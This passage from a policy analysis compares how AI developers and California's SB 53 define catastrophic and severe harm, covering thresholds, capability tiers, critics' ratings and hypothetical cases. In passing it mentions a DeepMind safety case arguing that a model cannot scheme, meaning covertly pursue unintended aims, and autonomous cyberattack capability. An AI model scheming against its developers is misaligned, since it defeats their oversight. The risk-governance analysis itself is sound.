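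Anthropic does not object to the lower threshold as law. In June 2026, it set out what it thinks governments should require of AI developers, writing mainly for the US federal government (Anthropic, 2026). Its proposed definition of catastrophic risk follows the structure of SB 53's but replaces the figures with "significant death, injury, or damage", which by itself could include a serious road accident. A footnote recommends a definition in line with SB 53's, which does specify the scale.

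The proposal would attach more consequences to that definition than California does. One option Anthropic offers legislators is a government agency that could act when an assessment finds that a deployed model poses a significant risk of catastrophic harm despite its safeguards. The agency could fine the developer, bar it from deploying further models until it corrected the problem, or in extreme cases restrict access to models already in use. If Congress combined those powers with California's figures, a significant risk of 51 deaths could be enough to keep a model off the market. This would happen less often because the proposal gives priority to four dangers: biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control and automated research.

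### OpenAI's paraphrase of the law

OpenAI announced its own compliance framework, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, on 28 May, five months after Anthropic published one. OpenAI (2026) described the Preparedness Framework as still "the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks. The new framework is meant to satisfy both SB 53 and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, and it uses the single term "systemic" for SB 53's catastrophic risks and the code's systemic risks. OpenAI explains that the Preparedness Framework "may use different definitions of catastrophic risk" because it is also meant to advance the science of managing severe risks.

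OpenAI's new framework covers foreseeable and material risks of severe harm, including the risk of a model playing a material part in one incident that causes "greater than 50 fatalities or $1 billion of property damages or losses". This wording paraphrases California's statute but leaves out serious injuries, which the statute also counts. A gas attack that killed ten people and seriously injured 300 would pass the statute's threshold but not the one in OpenAI's paraphrase.

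The omission of serious injuries is probably shorthand. OpenAI states elsewhere in the document that it covers catastrophic risks as the California law defines them, and the word "including" allows for harms outside those figures. The Assembly committee's September summary shortened the test in the same way, to "more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage". A company's paraphrase cannot change its legal duties, but this one could mislead an employee or journalist who reads only OpenAI's document. Adding "or serious injuries" would fix it.

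OpenAI now uses "severe harm" with two different meanings. In the Preparedness Framework, the phrase refers to disasters with thousands of victims or vast economic losses. In the Frontier Governance Framework, a risk of 51 deaths counts as a risk of severe harm. OpenAI mentions that its definitions of catastrophic risk may differ, but not that the meaning of "severe harm" has also changed.

The lower figure has had little visible effect on the capability levels. OpenAI sorts models into three tiers each for cyberattacks, CBRN threats and loss of control. The second tier for biological and chemical weapons covers a model that gives novices meaningfully more help in creating known threats than the tools available in 2021 did. The third covers a model that enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat. Both closely follow thresholds in the Preparedness Framework, which OpenAI wrote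 for harms with thousands of victims. The company may believe that the same abilities are the right warning signs for an attack with 51 victims and for one with 5,000, but it does not explain why.

The two documents differ most clearly in the dangers they cover. The Frontier Governance Framework includes harmful manipulation, such as election interference, which OpenAI had removed from the Preparedness Framework a year earlier. OpenAI calls its approach to this danger exploratory and has not yet set tiers for it.

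### The Preparedness Framework and Astra

In August 2026, after a security incident, OpenAI announced that it was rewriting the Preparedness Framework. In September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* reported that the company's Astra model met the framework's Critical threshold for cybersecurity.

That threshold describes what a model can do, and OpenAI repeats it almost word for word in the top cyber tier of the Frontier Governance Framework. A model reaches the threshold if it can, without human help, find unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems and write working attacks that exploit them. It also qualifies if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets when given only a general goal. Neither test includes a number of deaths or a sum of money.

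The finding therefore describes Astra's ability, not the harm it would cause. That harm would also depend on who could use the model, which systems they attacked, and how quickly defenders fixed the flaws.

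## Are the definitions too vague and too varied? The criticism and the replies

Critics make three complaints about how companies define catastrophic and severe harm: the wording is vague, some definitions give the size of a harm but not how likely it may be, and the definitions differ so much that an event can count under one but not another. All three complaints have some merit, but vagueness is a bigger problem in some policies than in others.

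### Vague words

The most detailed evidence comes from SaferAI, a nonprofit that rates how AI companies manage risk. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scores twelve companies' policies against 65 weighted criteria based on practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores on each criterion run from 0%, for a policy that does not mention it, to 100%. Anthropic scored highest overall, with 34%. OpenAI scored 33%, Google DeepMind scored 20%, and the median was 18%.

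All twelve companies scored below 25% on setting a risk tolerance, which is the most risk a company is willing to accept. Meta did best with 22%, followed by OpenAI with 16% and xAI with 13%. Stelling and colleagues object that companies use words such as "severe" and "acceptable" without any condition that an outsider could check. Google DeepMind scored 10% on a criterion that can be met by stating a tolerance only in words, because it refers to a "heightened risk of severe harm" without defining any of those terms.

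A policy can score well on that criterion without a number. Meta scored 75%, the highest mark, for describing the outcomes it wants to prevent. xAI scored 50% for a numerical threshold of more than 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage from weapons of mass destruction or cyberterrorism. Meta's mark seems generous, since one of its outcomes is "widespread economic damage" from scams, and a reader cannot tell how widespread the damage must be. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that they score whether a commitment is present, not how good it is.

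They also call their benchmark aspirational, so a low score does not mean a company has fallen behind its rivals. Some of the scores are now out of date. Anthropic's applies to version 2.2 of its policy, which did not define catastrophic risk, and Google DeepMind's applies to version 3.0.

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) suggests that the problem remains. It reports that companies have published fuller policies, but that these still sometimes lack quantitative thresholds. The institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of AI, advised Anthropic to replace its qualitative thresholds with quantitative ones tied to risk. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) gives the index's overall grades as 2.66 for Anthropic, 2.28 for OpenAI and 2.01 for Google DeepMind, but these are less useful here because they also cover matters such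 as governance and documented harms.

### Does the definition matter if thresholds trigger action?

One reply is that a harm definition only sets which dangers a policy covers, while capability thresholds determine when the company must act. The Frontier Model Forum's *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025) explains that most companies use capability thresholds because a model's abilities are easier to measure than the risk it poses. Testers don't need to agree on how many deaths would be catastrophic to find out whether a model helps a novice make a known pathogen.

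This reply works fairly well for OpenAI, whose thresholds mostly describe what a model can do, but badly for Google DeepMind. The commentary *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* points out that the company's tracked and critical levels for CBRN weapons differ only in the words "significant" and "severe". Staff therefore cannot tell the two levels apart without knowing what "severe" means.

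Outside reviewers found the same gap in a Google DeepMind safety case. The company had argued that a model was incapable of scheming, that is, of covertly pursuing aims its developers did not intend. In *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026), the reviewers report finding no formal definition of severe harm and no classification of harms by type, likelihood or detectability. They found only examples, such as persuasion and cyberoffense, which are kinds of activity and don't indicate the scale of harm. A safety case should show that a risk is acceptably small, which is hard for a reviewer to judge without knowing which harms count.

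### Would a figure give false precision?

Companies can also reply that a number would look more exact than the evidence allows. The Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025) makes the related point that nuclear engineers can often estimate risk from records of how frequently components fail, whereas risk estimates for frontier AI are mostly qualitative, and any numbers tend to come from experts.

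That is a good reason to be cautious about the likelihood of a harm, but a weaker reason to leave its size undefined. A company that sets its threshold at 1,000 deaths is choosing what its policy covers, not measuring anything, so the figure cannot be too precise. Governments differ on whether to give a figure. The Forum cites Britain's National Risk Register, which calls an event catastrophic if it kills more than 1,000 people or causes tens of billions of pounds of economic damage. It also cites the US Federal Emergency Management Agency, which refers to "extraordinary levels of mass casualties, damage, or disruption" and gives no figure.

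Any numerical threshold for severe harm is partly arbitrary. *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (Alaga, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) sets its threshold at 10,000 deaths or $100 billion in economic costs and acknowledges that this is partly arbitrary. But an arbitrary figure is still useful because outsiders can see when a company changes it. Stelling and colleagues lowered Google DeepMind's score for risk tolerance after version 3.0 of its framework replaced specific descriptions with more general ones. A company that has never published a figure can narrow what it means by "severe" without changing its published text.

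### Vague standards for safeguards

Some criticism that seems aimed at the definitions is about how well safeguards must work. Version 2 of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, published in 2025, requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. In a review titled *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, Zach Stein-Perlman, who runs a scorecard of AI companies' safety practices, wrote that this "doesn't really say anything", since a company should sufficiently minimise the risk from any dangerous ability. The review does not criticise OpenAI's definition of severe harm.

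Stein-Perlman also found OpenAI's threshold for biological and chemical weapons unclear. A model reaches it by giving novices meaningful help, but OpenAI does not specify whether the model must enable one novice in 10,000 or every novice to make a weapon.

A more exact definition of harm would not settle either point. Even if everyone agreed that severe harm begins at 1,000 victims, OpenAI would still have to decide what yearly chance of it was low enough, such as one in 100 or one in a million.

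### A size without a likelihood

If an attack would kill 1,000 people and has a one-in-100 chance of happening each year, the expected toll is 10 deaths a year. If the chance is one in a million, the expected toll is 0.001 deaths a year. A definition that specifies only the 1,000 deaths covers both risks, although one is 10,000 times as great as the other. It also leaves out smaller harms that are more likely. An attack that would kill 40 people and has a one-in-four chance each year also has an expected toll of 10 deaths a year, yet it falls below even California's threshold.

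Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) observed in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* that companies mostly asked whether a model could cause large-scale harm and paid less attention to how likely that was. This can make a policy too strict as well as too lax, because a dangerous ability may do little harm if attackers can't get access to the model or if society has strengthened its defences. They argue that companies should therefore set risk thresholds, which combine the severity of a harm with its likelihood. A company might decide, for example, that its model must not raise the chance of a cyberattack causing a given amount of damage by more than a given number of percentage points.

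Other industries do set such limits. In US aviation, a failure that would prevent a plane from continuing to fly and land safely should have a probability of no more than one in a billion per flight-hour. For accidents that kill many people, regulators often set lower frequency limits for larger death tolls.

In the survey that Anderson-Samways and colleagues used, British and Czech risk limits differ by a factor of a million, even for accidents of the same size. Two AI companies could likewise agree on what counts as a catastrophe but accept very different amounts of risk.

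None of the twelve companies that Stelling and colleagues assessed expresses its risk tolerance as a combination of severity and probability. OpenAI scored 10% on this criterion because it puts figures on severe harm but does not specify what probability of such harm it would accept. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that frontier safety policies typically lack explicit quantitative risk thresholds, unlike risk management in aviation or nuclear power.

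### An attempt to work out Anthropic's limit

Anderson-Samways and colleagues tried to infer a risk limit from Anthropic's 2023 policy. Anthropic had tentatively suggested that a model would reach its fourth safety level once AI became the primary source of risk in a major area, such as biological weapons. They took this to mean that the risk from AI would have to equal the risk from everything else. They cited an estimate that, each year, the chance of a biological attack carried out without AI killing at least 1,000 people is more than one in 100. On that reading, the limit was about one in 100 a year, 100 times the most lenient limit they found in other industries.

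The one-in-100 figure describes the risk of catastrophe before safeguards, at the point where stricter safeguards would begin to apply, and it depends on an uncertain estimate and a tentative phrase. It therefore does not show that Anthropic was willing to accept that level of risk.

Anderson-Samways and colleagues' objection to a relative threshold is more persuasive. If advances in biotechnology raised the risk without AI to 10% a year, the risk from AI could rise to 10% before a model reached the fourth level. A company could also choose whichever estimate of the existing risk suited it. They recommended an absolute limit instead, which they thought a government or industry body should eventually set.

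### The industry's answer

The Frontier Model Forum accepts that risk thresholds would connect a company's decisions most directly to harm, but says companies cannot yet estimate the risks reliably, because they have few past incidents to learn from, AI may fail in new ways, and the outcome depends on how people and institutions respond. Attackers also adapt, which makes misuse harder to predict than the failure of a machine part. The Forum adds that companies should not decide alone how much risk is acceptable in exchange for AI's benefits, and it calls for public discussion.

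Koessler and colleagues agree with much of this. They recommend that companies use risk thresholds to help set capability thresholds, then rely mainly on the capability thresholds to decide whether to release a model. They also warn that a strict risk limit would tempt companies to produce low estimates. They still favor writing down a limit, because a company that decides in advance how much risk it will accept cannot so easily talk itself into accepting more once a model is ready.

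The industry's answer justifies not basing the decision on a number alone, but a company should still have a number, because it can state how much risk it would accept before it can measure how close it is to that limit. The need for public discussion is a reason to publish a provisional limit, such as a one-in-10,000 yearly chance of 1,000 deaths, since this would give the public a specific proposal to debate.

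### Four cases under six definitions

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* also finds that companies' policies "vary substantially in scope, thresholds, and enforceability". Four cases show how much the definitions of harm contribute to this variation. Each assumes that the harm would not have happened without a frontier model.

- NotPetya, a self-spreading program that Russian military hackers released in Ukraine in 2017, wiped computers at companies around the world. A White House assessment put the damage at about $10 billion, and there were no confirmed deaths.
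- A terrorist group releases a nerve agent that kills 200 people and injures nobody else.
- Four hundred unconnected poisoners, all using the same model, kill five people each, or 2,000 in total.
- A group engineers and releases a virus that causes a pandemic on the scale of COVID-19, with millions of deaths.

| Definition | NotPetya | 200 deaths in one attack | 2,000 deaths in 400 incidents | Pandemic |
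|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2023 | No | No | No clear answer | Yes |
| OpenAI, 2025 | No | No | No clear answer | Yes |
| Google DeepMind, 2026 | No answer | No answer | No answer | Yes, on any sensible reading |
| Anthropic, 2026 | No clear answer | No clear answer | No clear answer | Yes |
| xAI, 2025 | Only if it counts as "cyberterrorist" | Yes | No clear answer | Yes |
| California, SB 53 | Only if the model acted without meaningful human oversight and property damage passed $1 billion | Yes | No | Yes |

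The pandemic is the smallest event that all six definitions cover. NotPetya is the most surprising case. In 2018 the White House called it the most destructive and costly cyberattack in history, but its damage would have to be about 20 times as great to reach the "hundreds of billions" of dollars in OpenAI's definition. It would also fall short of the guide from the Frontier Model Forum, of which OpenAI is a member. The guide describes large-scale economic damage as tens of billions of dollars, a tenth of OpenAI's figure.

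The 400 poisonings raise a different problem, which is whether separate incidents can be added together. Only California's SB 53 settles this. It excludes the poisonings because a single incident must meet its threshold, and each of these kills five people. Anthropic's 2023 definition and OpenAI's current one leave the question open. This could matter in practice, since a model that helps many people do moderate harm may be more likely than one that helps a single group kill thousands.

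Researchers' definitions differ even more. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), a paper on safety cases, cites a definition of catastrophic harm that starts at billions of dollars or thousands of deaths. Chin's *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) gives several million deaths as an example, which is tens of thousands of times California's threshold.

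### How much the variation matters

The companies can reply that they largely agree on which dangers to guard against. The Frontier Model Forum reports that all its members cover at least two of three areas: CBRN weapons, advanced cyberattacks and autonomous AI behaviour. Capability thresholds may also cover harms that the definitions leave out. For example, OpenAI's High threshold for cybersecurity covers automated attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. A model that could plan and carry out an attack like NotPetya by itself would probably reach that threshold, even though the damage would not count as severe harm under OpenAI's definition. Alaga and colleagues add that some flexibility lets developers fit a policy to their own circumstances.

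These replies show that the variation weakens safeguards less than the table might suggest, but they don't help readers compare companies. If two companies report that their models pose little catastrophic risk, one may have considered attacks that kill 200 people and the other may not have.

*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) notes that the companies also measure added risk from different starting points. According to the Forum, Anthropic's initial assessments in 2025 compared a model with what was possible in 2023, while Microsoft's comparison included the open-weight models available at the time. The Forum warns that a moving baseline can hide a gradual rise in risk. If the yearly chance of a catastrophic attack is 1% and ten successive models each add 0.1 percentage points, the risk doubles to 2%, even though each developer can call its own contribution small.

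A single definition can also cover too wide a range of harms. OpenAI's definition of severe harm includes both an attack that kills a few thousand people and the extinction of humanity, although extinction would kill more than a million times as many people. Anderson-Samways and colleagues suggest that the permitted likelihood of an event should be inversely proportional to its death toll. A company that accepted a one-in-10,000 yearly chance of 1,000 deaths would then accept a one-in-10-million yearly chance of a million deaths. For the deaths of all eight billion people, the limit would be about one in 80 billion a year, and no existing method could show that a company had met it.
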